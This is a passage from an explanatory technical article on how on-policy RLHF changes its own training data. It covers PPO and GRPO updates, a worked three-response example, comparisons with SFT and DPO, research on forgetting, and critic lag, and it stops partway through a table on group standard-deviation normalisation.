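# Non-stationary training data in on-policy RLHF: how each policy update changes later batches

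## What changes in the training data each time the policy is updated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining on a large body of text makes the model fluent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to answer requests by training it to reproduce the responses in a fixed dataset. RLHF usually comes after both. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the second network gives its answers higher scores.

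*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. For language models, the usual reference is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents InstructGPT's sequence of steps as standard.

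In its standard on-policy form, RLHF trains the model on responses that the model itself has just generated. Each update changes the model, the changed model writes different responses, and those responses become the data for the next update. The training data are therefore non-stationary, meaning that their distribution shifts during training. This shift is intended, because a model that wrote the same answers after training as before would have learned nothing. But it makes a training run hard to interpret. The average score, the average response length and the distance from the starting model can all drift even when the settings stay fixed, and the drift may come from ordinary learning or from a fault.

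### One turn of the loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy (or, in some texts, the actor). For any prompt x, it defines a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y|x). The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook, describes a loop that begins with a prompt from a stored collection. The policy generates a response, called a rollout when it is sampled for training. The reward model, trained on human comparisons, scores the prompt and rollout with a single number. The algorithm also measures how far the policy has moved by comparing the probability it assigns to the rollout with the probability assigned by the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning (usually the SFT model). It then converts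 each score into an advantage, the difference between the response's score and the policy's expected score on that prompt. The update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The loop then repeats with new rollouts from the updated policy.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 31,000 unlabelled prompts and 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512. That makes 500 batches, with each prompt appearing about eight times, and the current policy wrote a new response each time. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, has the same pattern, with a million rollouts over 116,722 prompts, or roughly eight and a half passes. The prompts in such a run are therefore as stationary as any supervised dataset, and only the responses change.

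How often the data change relative to the policy depends on the set-up. OpenAI split each InstructGPT batch into eight minibatches and made one pass over them, so the policy was updated eight times before it generated new data. The summarisation reproduction makes four passes over each batch. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) samples eight responses to each of 128 prompts, takes one gradient step on the resulting 1,024 rollouts, and then discards them. Its rewards are partly verifiable, meaning that an automatic check of the answer replaces the learned reward model, but the sampling works the same way. All three set-ups count as on-policy in the usual loose sense, in which rollouts come from the current policy or from one at most a few updates old. Each cycle needs fresh generation, fresh scoring and another update, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as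 computationally demanding and often harder to stabilise than training on a fixed set of examples.

### What the updates try to maximise

The loop climbs an objective that most RLHF papers write in more or less this form:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

θ stands for the policy's parameters, r(x, y) for the reward model's score, and E for an average over prompts from the collection and responses from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π_θ has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over responses generated by the policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

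The KL coefficient β sets how many points of reward one nat of movement has to earn. Liu and colleagues give the reason for having a penalty at all: the learned reward is imperfect, and without a restraint the policy may drift far from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05 for most of its runs. Those two values say little about which penalty was stricter, since different reward models produce scores on very different scales. (The main InstructGPT models also had a third term, which raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text. That text comes from a fixed dataset and does not depend on the policy.)

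The reason the method needs fresh rollouts lies in the gradient of this objective. For a single prompt, the reward part of J is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π_θ(y) · r(y)

The parameters appear only in π_θ, because the reward model is frozen. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is

E[ r(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ], with y drawn from π_θ

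An algorithm can estimate the policy gradient by sampling, provided that the samples come from the current π_θ. Each update changes that distribution, so an old batch used without correction estimates the gradient at the old parameters.

The same formula explains why algorithms use advantages instead of raw scores. Probabilities always sum to one, so ∇ log π_θ(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Subtracting the same number from every score on a prompt therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Subtracting the expected score, which gives the advantage, mainly reduces noise in the gradient estimate, as Lambert explains.

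*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a local procedure that changes behaviour in the states the current model visits. A pattern of reasoning that the policy often uses gets feedback, but a phrasing it never produces gets none, however highly the reward model would have scored it.

Two update algorithms recur throughout the literature. One is PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which alternates between collecting a batch with the current policy and making several passes of gradient steps over it. PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts the policy's expected score, and subtracts this prediction from the actual score. It clips the objective so that a single batch gives little incentive to change any sampled token's probability by more than a set fraction.

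Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO uses the group's mean score in place of the critic. *OR Else* (2026) explains that, with reward-model scores, a positive advantage means a response beat its group's average. The standard version also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, and it keeps PPO's clipping.

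### Three meanings of "moving target"

The "moving target" in this kind of training can mean the responses in the batch, the statistics computed from them, or the objective. These behave differently, so readers of training curves need to distinguish them.

The distribution of sampled responses changes at every update because the policy is the sampling distribution. The change can be larger than the change in parameters would suggest. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), on reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks, notes that a language model's output distribution is highly sensitive to its parameters. One reason is that changes in token probabilities multiply across a response. If an update makes each token of a 200-token response 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about seven times more probable.

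In online reinforcement learning generally, not just with language models, the training data normally depend on the learner, even when the environment and reward function never change. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the online setting as one in which the learner can gather data only through its own interactions with the environment, and the offline setting as one with a static dataset of past samples.

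Mean reward, measured KL and mean response length are averages over the batch, so they change when the batch does. Advantages change too, because the expected score that the algorithm subtracts is an average over the policy's responses. The critic in PPO has to predict this expected score while the policy keeps changing. A frozen reward model's score for a given prompt and response stays the same throughout the run, so a rise in mean reward means that high-scoring responses have become more common.

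The objective J changes only when the reward model, the reference policy, β or the mix of prompts changes. Teams sometimes make these changes on purpose. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (the InstructGPT paper) notes that one can alternate between collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model and a new policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) tests a similar scheme, which collects preference data with the newest policy and refits the reward model every 400 batches. A team may also replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy (a reference reset), or change the mix of prompts during the run. An automatic rule that adjusts β during the run also changes J. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* kept β fixed within each run and noted that most recent implementations had moved away from adaptive coefficients.

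With all four frozen, J is a fixed function of the parameters, so the same parameters give the same J at any point in the run (up to sampling error, if one estimates it from rollouts). The objective is therefore stationary, even though the training data change with the policy. Under a frozen objective, a lasting jump in mean reward means that the policy has changed. If somebody replaced the reward model at that step, the jump may reflect only a new scale of scores.

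The objective J can stay fixed and still be a poor one, because the reward model was trained on responses from an earlier policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reward model fits human preferences less well as the policy moves away from those responses.

### An example with three responses

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses. A has 50 tokens and a reward score of 0, B has 100 tokens and a score of 1, and C has 200 tokens and a score of 2. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each update multiplies a response's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, A's value stays the same, B's doubles and C's quadruples. In the first update, the multiplication gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum of 1.6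 gives new probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

| | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (50 tokens, score 0) | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| Probability of B (100 tokens, score 1) | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.353 |
| Probability of C (200 tokens, score 2) | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.471 |
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| Mean length in tokens | 80 | 106 | 138 |
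| KL from the start in nats | 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The update is an idealisation based on natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures steps by how much they change the distribution. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that when the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, this method multiplies each probability by the exponential of a step size times the advantage, then rescales the results. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the same rule with raw values in place of advantages. The two versions agree because subtracting the mean score changes all the factors by the same ratio, which the rescaling removes. Doubling per point of score corresponds to a step size of ln 2, about 0.69, which is far larger than in real training but keeps the numbers easy to follow.

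The responses themselves are the same in every column. C always has 200 tokens and a score of 2, but its advantage falls from 1.5 to 1.13 to 0.71 because the mean score rises. The mean length increases by 73%, even though the reward model in this example has no term for length, because the longer responses happen to have higher scores. The KL comes from the same shift in probabilities. After the first update, the log-ratios of new to old probability are −0.47 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.92 for C, and weighting them by the new probabilities gives 0.14 nats.

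These updates use the reward without the KL penalty. If repeated for long enough, they would put nearly all the probability on C. We can still calculate the penalised objective J at each stage, with the starting policy as the reference and β set to 0.72, which is far above the values that teams use but convenient here. J is 0.50 at the start, 0.78 after one update and 0.88 after two. A third update would raise the mean reward again, to 1.62, but J would fall to 0.81 because the KL penalty would increase by more than the reward.

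So J has a peak that stays fixed while the data change. Liu and colleagues give the general formula for the best policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). For β = 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, this is the policy in the last column of the table. Under that policy, the penalised score (the reward minus β times the log-ratio) is 0.88 for A, B and C. No response has an advantage over another once the penalty is included, so the expected gradient of J is zero. An algorithm that included the penalty and reached this policy would have no systematic tendency to move away from it, and its later batches would differ only through random sampling.

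Updates in real training are much noisier than those in the table because the algorithm has access only to a handful of rollouts, not to the three probabilities. If it draws a group of eight from the starting policy, there is a 43% chance that the group contains no C, in which case the best response gets no direct reinforcement from that group. The chance drops to 10% after one idealised update and to 0.6% after two. How much the algorithm can learn about C from a batch therefore depends on how far the policy has already moved towards C.

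The policy uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so a gradient step on one prompt also shifts the probabilities of responses to other prompts, including those outside the batch.

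## How does this differ from supervised fine-tuning?

SFT and on-policy RL both work by changing the log-probabilities of responses. For a single prompt, they move the parameters in these directions:

SFT: E[ ∇ log π_θ(y) ], with y drawn from the dataset

Policy gradient: E[ A(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ], with y drawn from π_θ

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out two differences between RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In RL the policy generates the responses, whereas SFT takes them from fixed annotations. RL also pushes down the probability of responses whose advantage A(y) is negative, while SFT only pushes probabilities up.

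The SFT gradient also changes during training, since ∇ log π_θ depends on the current parameters, but it is always an average over the same responses in the same proportions.

### What the loss measures

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) splits the SFT loss into the KL divergence from the distribution that produced the training responses to the model, and the entropy of that distribution. Training cannot change the entropy, so the loss has a fixed minimum, and the gap between the loss and that minimum measures how badly the model fits the data. A team can compute the same loss on held-out responses and use it to compare any two checkpoints. If the held-out loss rises while the training loss falls, the model is memorising.

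An RL run also reports a loss, usually some version of the negative advantage-weighted log-probability. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up course, warns that this loss does not measure performance. Its gradient is right for improving performance when it is computed at the current parameters on data generated with those parameters, but after one update the loss is no longer connected to performance.

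GRPO's objective, for example, multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Before the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1. The advantages in each group sum to zero by construction, so the objective is also zero (leaving aside any KL term), whether the policy solves a tenth of its problems or nine tenths.

A lower loss on a fixed batch doesn't show that the policy has improved. Without clipping, a response with a negative advantage contributes |A| · log π to the loss. The loss keeps falling without limit as that response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to responses outside the batch. To check for improvement, a team has to generate and score new responses.

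An epoch also means something different in RL than in SFT. A second epoch of SFT shows the model the same responses again, so repeated epochs risk memorisation, whereas a second pass over the prompts in RL produces new responses from a changed policy. PPO's several passes over one batch are closer to SFT epochs, because they reuse old responses.

### Recovering from a bad update

Suppose a good response has a probability of 10%, like C in the three-response example, and a bad update cuts this to 0.1%. If the response is in an SFT dataset, the model trains on it again in the next epoch. The gradient on its logit (the unnormalised score behind its probability) is 1 − p, where p is the probability, so the gradient rises from 0.9 to 0.999 and pushes the probability back up slightly more strongly than before.

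If an RL update wrongly lowers a response's probability p from 10% to 0.1%, the expected gradient on its logit, which is p times the advantage, falls roughly a hundredfold. In a group of eight samples, the chance of drawing the response at least once drops from 57% to 0.8%, so the update has removed most of the data that would have corrected it.

Frequent mistakes are easier for RL to fix because they appear in many rollouts and score low each time. SFT never samples from the model, so its training data contains no direct information about the model's own mistakes.

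### States and exposure bias

A language model generates each token based on the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response written so far. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* calls the prompt and prefix together a state. In SFT, someone else wrote the prefix, but when the model answers a real request, it continues a prefix it generated itself.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on worked solutions that are all correct. If it makes an arithmetic slip in the third line of its own solution, it has to write the fourth line from a mistaken one, a situation that never appeared in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the model's own outputs exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the problem to 2011 research on imitation learning and describes early remedies that exposed the learner to its own outputs during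 training.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) argues that in the worst case the accumulated error grows with the square of the response length. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a wrong token at each step while its prefix resembles the training data. Over 200 tokens, that would be 0.2 wrong tokens on average. If the first mistake makes the prefix unlike the training data and every later token is also wrong, the average rises to about 19. Real models often recover, so this average is an upper bound.

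*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) provides some direct evidence of the effect. When a student model was trained on a teacher's responses, longer training responses made the mismatch worse, judging by how often the student's own responses got cut off. Adding even a small amount of data with student-written prefixes gave measurable gains.

On-policy RL avoids this mismatch because the policy generates every prefix it trains on, but the feedback is sparser. A 200-token response gives SFT 200 targets, one per token, while a reward model typically gives the whole response a single score.

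### Methods in between

Many methods fall between training on a fixed dataset and training on fresh rollouts. The most useful way to order them is by where the training responses come from and how often they are replaced.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Never |
| Offline DPO | The SFT model or other models | Never |
| Iterative SFT or DPO | The policy at the start of each round | Every round |
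| Semi-online DPO | A recent copy of the policy | Every s updates |
| On-policy distillation | The student model | Usually every batch |
| PPO and GRPO | The policy | Every batch |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. The original form of DPO uses a fixed dataset of pairs, as SFT uses a fixed dataset.

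In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a copy of the model generates the responses, and the trainer updates this copy every s steps. At s = 1 the method is fully online, and larger values move it towards offline training. *BPO* (2024) calls training online if it uses samples from any intermediate version of the model, but on-policy only if the samples consistently come from the current version.

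#### DPO and responses outside the dataset

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong with fixed pairs. The reference policy assigns three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes it. That policy gives the third response 90% of the time, even though the dataset never compares that response with another. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the KL penalty on a response that the reference policy never gives is infinite.

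The example shows what the loss permits, not necessarily what gradient descent finds, so Xu and colleagues also tested DPO on a real safety dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Plain DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. They suspected that the model's usual responses differed too much from those in the preference data, so they fine-tuned it on safe responses from the same dataset before DPO, which raised the rate to 71.8%. They then tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses each round and a learned reward model labels them. This reached 99.9% by the third round. The model trained with PPO reached 99.5% and was much more helpful.

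Discarding pairs in which both responses were safe, or both unsafe, also helped. It raised offline DPO to 95.8% without new data, though it made the model less helpful. The choice of pairs therefore seems to have caused a good part of the original problem.

Training on fresh responses did not always improve on SFT. On competitive programming problems, where test cases replaced the reward model, the success rate was 15.2% after SFT. It fell to 0% with offline DPO and 3.2% with iterative DPO, but rose to 22.4% with PPO.

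#### The same pairs, used later

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of timing in *Direct Nash Optimization*. Their method resembles iterative DPO. In each of three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote five responses per prompt, GPT-4-Turbo graded them alongside its own answer, and the model trained on the resulting pairs. The final model won 25.0% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat responses, compared with 18.2% for offline DPO on the original dataset. Correcting for response length changes the scores to 22.6% and 19.5%, which shrinks the gap from nearly seven points to about three.

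They then pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the initial model on them in a single pass. The win rate was about 18%, compared with 25.0% when the same pairs were used in the original rounds. In the single pass, many of the pairs came from later versions of the model than the one being trained. This is good evidence that the match between the data and the current policy matters, although it comes from one experiment, and the score on a second, much smaller benchmark went up.

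Iterating also lets errors accumulate. Rosset and colleagues note that a fault in the grading carries over into later rounds, since each round builds on the previous model's outputs. The only fix they found was to go back to the round where the fault first appeared.

#### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model supplies a target for each token. This keeps the dense feedback of SFT but applies it to states that the student reaches. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that in the common version, which minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, the gradient has the form of a policy gradient. The student in effect gets a reward for writing tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability.

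On-policy sampling removes the student's exposure bias but gives the teacher a similar problem, because the teacher now has to continue text that it would not have written. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) finds that a teacher that performs well on its own does not necessarily give good guidance on a student's prefixes, and proposes training the teacher on those prefixes first.

### Does on-policy data reduce forgetting?

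Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several recent papers report that RL causes less forgetting than SFT does. Most of this evidence comes from runs with verifiable rewards rather than a learned reward model.

Shenfeld and colleagues used RL and SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. For mathematics and science, the SFT runs used correct solutions from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Because the amount of forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task gains and forgetting. As the new skill improved, scores on six benchmarks of existing skills hardly changed with RL but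 fell substantially with SFT.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern across two model families and three target tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points for their larger models. "Gain" is the improvement on the target task, and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks, so a negative drop means the other tasks improved slightly on average.

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
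|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

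Some of the performance lost after SFT may reflect format more than knowledge. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's win rate on a conversation benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero, which suggests the model had started treating every request as a puzzle. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing the models' internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, so format probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

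#### Isolating the cause

Besides training on different data, GRPO differs from SFT in using negative examples, advantages and usually a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of negative examples on the science task. An on-policy method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method with negative examples behaved like SFT.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off without the KL penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, without an advantage estimate. It caused little forgetting but often produced much smaller gains, such as 7.5 points on the Llama arithmetic task, compared with 60.4 for GRPO.

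Chen and colleagues had each initial model write five answers per prompt and used the correct ones for SFT. Models trained this way forgot far more than those trained with RL. On general knowledge, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model dropped 34.6 points, against 0.3 with GRPO. But when the researchers generated new answers at the start of every epoch, two Qwen models matched or beat the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, so the data did not need to be refreshed after every update.

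#### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model. Suppose a base model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. If training makes the model always correct and keeps those answers in their original proportions, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.92 nats. If an SFT dataset contains only the second answer, the trained model is also always correct, but the divergence is 2.30 nats. On-policy RL tends towards the nearer solution because it reweights answers the model already produces. Their proof of this assumes a correct-or-incorrect reward and a convex family of policies, and neural networks don't generally meet the convexity condition.

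They measure distance as the KL divergence between the base model and the trained policy on the new task, averaged over the base model's responses. The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL, which is averaged over the trained policy's responses. Their measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language-model experiments. In the toy task, they could also calculate the fully correct set of labels closest to the base model and use it for SFT. The resulting model forgot less than the RL model did. This suggests that on-policy data is one way to stay close to the base model and that carefully chosen offline data is another. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) takes the second approach, using a gradually moving target to limit how far offline SFT shifts the model.

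Chen and colleagues are less convinced that this distance predicts forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so distance accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned general knowledge, SFT on its own answers moved it 3.0 units and lowered its scores on other tasks by 14.0 points. SFT on another model's answers moved it farther, 9.2 units, but lowered those scores less, by 11.9 points.

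In theory, the initial model's correct answers are samples from the correct distribution closest to that model, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. In practice, it moved the Llama model 39.3 units on general knowledge, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. This is probably because training for two epochs on at most five answers per prompt teaches the model those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from. Regenerating the answers would limit this, which is consistent with the success of the epoch-by-epoch version.

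Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on which direction of the KL divergence each method minimises. SFT penalises the model for missing any part of the target distribution, while RL penalises it for producing outputs outside it. In their simulation, when the policy had separate peaks for old and new skills, the RL objective could move the new peak and leave the old one largely unchanged. With a single peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. RL also began to forget when the new target was far away.

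### How far the argument goes

The experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how much of its original score on two other benchmarks the model kept. It is a useful check because it includes a gentle SFT run.

| Run | GSM8K score | Share of other scores kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.448 | – |
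| Heavy SFT | 0.420 | 0.83 |
| Mild SFT | 0.512 | 1.00 |
| On-policy RL | 0.472 | 0.99 |

In one very small study, heavy SFT, with five epochs and a high learning rate, damaged even the skill it was meant to teach. With mild SFT, the model forgot nothing and learned more than it did with RL. The study used one model, one target task and a minimal RL implementation, so its RL score is weak evidence of what a well-tuned run would achieve. But it does show that SFT doesn't have to cause forgetting.

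Chen and colleagues tried SFT with a lower learning rate. This reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same target accuracy, even with more epochs. Whether a lower learning rate is enough probably depends on how much the model has to change to learn the task.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) poses the most direct challenge. It varied the source of the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately, and found no consistent advantage for on-policy responses in final accuracy or forgetting. It concluded that the learning rate governs forgetting. On-policy responses did help models generalise to harder versions of the tasks. However, these were distillation experiments, where the student imitates a teacher regardless of who writes the prefixes. On-policy RL has no such outside target, which may be why the results differ. Shenfeld and colleagues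 also varied the learning rate for both methods and still found that RL had the better trade-off.

Even if RL reliably makes a model forget less of what it can do on other tasks, the training may still be unstable, in that it fails to keep improving the model on the task at hand. In one of Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, all the runs trained on the policy's own responses, and test cases again provided the reward. A basic PPO run with batches of 64 cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With normalised advantages the rate was 38.1%, and with larger batches as well it was 42.3%.

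## Why can the same response be reinforced early in training and discouraged later?

In the three-response example, the reward model is frozen, so B scores 1 in every batch. B's advantage starts at +0.50, falls to +0.13 after one update and reaches −0.29 after two, because the policy's mean score rises past 1. Even if the reward model is entirely correct, B goes from being better than the policy's average response to being worse.

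With small updates, B's probability would rise from 30% to a peak of about 38% when the mean score reached 1, then fall towards zero as C took over. The updates in the example are so large that B's probability starts to fall one step early, while its advantage is still slightly positive. This rise and fall is how the method should work, since maximising the expected score eventually requires moving B's probability to C.

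B would decline even without a baseline, because subtracting one doesn't change the expected gradient. Each sampled B would still raise B's probability, but each sampled C would raise C's probability twice as strongly, partly by lowering B's.

The baseline mainly makes this comparison less noisy. At the starting policy, a single rollout estimates the gradient on B's logit with a variance of 0.16 from raw scores and 0.05 after subtracting the mean. If the reward model gave scores of 10, 11 and 12 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the raw variance would be about 24, but the variance with the baseline would still be 0.05. Any such offset is arbitrary, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores.

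Lambert describes several baselines: an average over the batch, a moving average, the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, and a critic. GRPO's group mean is nearly the same as the third. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the group mean gives the same advantages multiplied by a constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. The group mean comes from the current policy but is noisy because the group is small. A critic may be more precise, but it was trained on responses from earlier policies.

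### A critic that lags behind the policy

A critic learns by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the returns in the rollouts, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains. The return at a token is the reward still to come, which in RLHF is usually the final score minus any remaining KL penalties. If the critic in our example still predicts 0.50 after two updates, B gets an advantage of +0.50 instead of the correct −0.29.

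This error raises the advantages of A, B and C by the same amount, so it cancels in expectation and only adds noise. It becomes more serious when the algorithm bootstraps, which means using the critic's prediction at a later token in place of the rest of the observed return. PPO usually does this to some degree. The later prediction depends on the token the policy just chose, so its error no longer cancels and can bias the gradient.

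Basnet (2026), in *Not All Transitions Matter*, describes the resulting feedback loop. For a language model, it would go like this:

1. The policy generates a batch, and the critic fits the returns in it.
2. The policy update makes some previously rare prefixes common. It also changes the expected score from familiar prefixes, because the policy now continues them differently.
3. The critic's predictions on the next batch are out of date. With bootstrapping, the critic's own training targets contain some of these predictions, so it partly learns from its own errors.
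4. The errors distort the advantages, and the policy update reinforces some tokens that it should have discouraged.
5. The policy moves to prefixes on which the critic has even less training, and the errors grow.

Basnet argues that this loop exists but doesn't isolate it in an experiment. He uses small control tasks, such as balancing a pole, to test whether PPO trains more steadily when it drops some of the steps in each batch.

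Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, provide measurements from language models trained with verifiable rewards. They track the critic's explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

The critic's explained variance, 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G), measures how well its predictions V match the observed returns G. A perfect prediction gives 1, a constant gives 0, and a negative value means that subtracting the critic's prediction adds more noise than it removes. When a model was trained with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic did worse than a constant for roughly the first 150 steps. During that time the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. In another game, adding random noise to a fully trained critic made performance steadily worse as the noise increased, which shows that a bad critic can cause bad training.

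The Sokoban critic had too little training, though, rather than outdated training. *S3AC* (2026) comes closer to testing lag by comparing a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's rollouts with one pretrained on rollouts from policies of different strengths. The second critic was more accurate early in RL, and the gap narrowed as the first adapted. The policy trained with the second critic also improved faster and performed better after the same number of updates.

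#### Remedies for critic lag

The simplest remedy is a critic warm-up, which improves the critic's predictions before they affect the policy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* starts the critic from the weights of its learned reward model. Pan and colleagues trained the critic alone for 200 steps, and the policy then learned faster and more steadily.

A short critic warm-up may not be enough. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), the critic's loss dropped quickly as its predictions reached the right range, then more slowly as it learned which tokens were advantageous. The slow stage substantially affected the final policy. Warm-up on the initial policy's rollouts also can't prepare the critic for later policies, which is why *S3AC* uses broader pretraining.

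Another remedy is to train the critic faster than the policy. Basnet cites phasic policy gradient, which trains the critic in a separate phase so that it can reuse the data more often. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the critic 30 times the policy's learning rate when training a model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. They had only one rollout per task, so they had no group mean to use as a baseline. The success rate on a terminal benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, but the run included several other stabilising measures. Yang, Shi and colleagues also caution that a well-calibrated critic doesn't guarantee a better policy.

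A team can also reset the critic by reinitialising some or all of its weights during the run. This removes outdated predictions along with everything useful the critic has learned. Because the untrained critic did so poorly on Sokoban, a reset critic probably needs another warm-up before the policy relies on it again.

Pan and colleagues' method uses the critic when its explained variance is positive and the mean return for the prompt when it isn't. On Sokoban, it solved 60.4% of puzzles, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. The gap was much smaller on mathematics, where it scored 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. These are each method's best validation scores on only 32 problems, sampled 16 times each, so the mathematics result is weak evidence. But PPO's lead over GRPO on Sokoban suggests that a critic can be worth using even if it performs poorly at first.

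### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO has no critic whose estimates can become outdated, but dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a different problem. The table shows how this division affects four groups of four responses.

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
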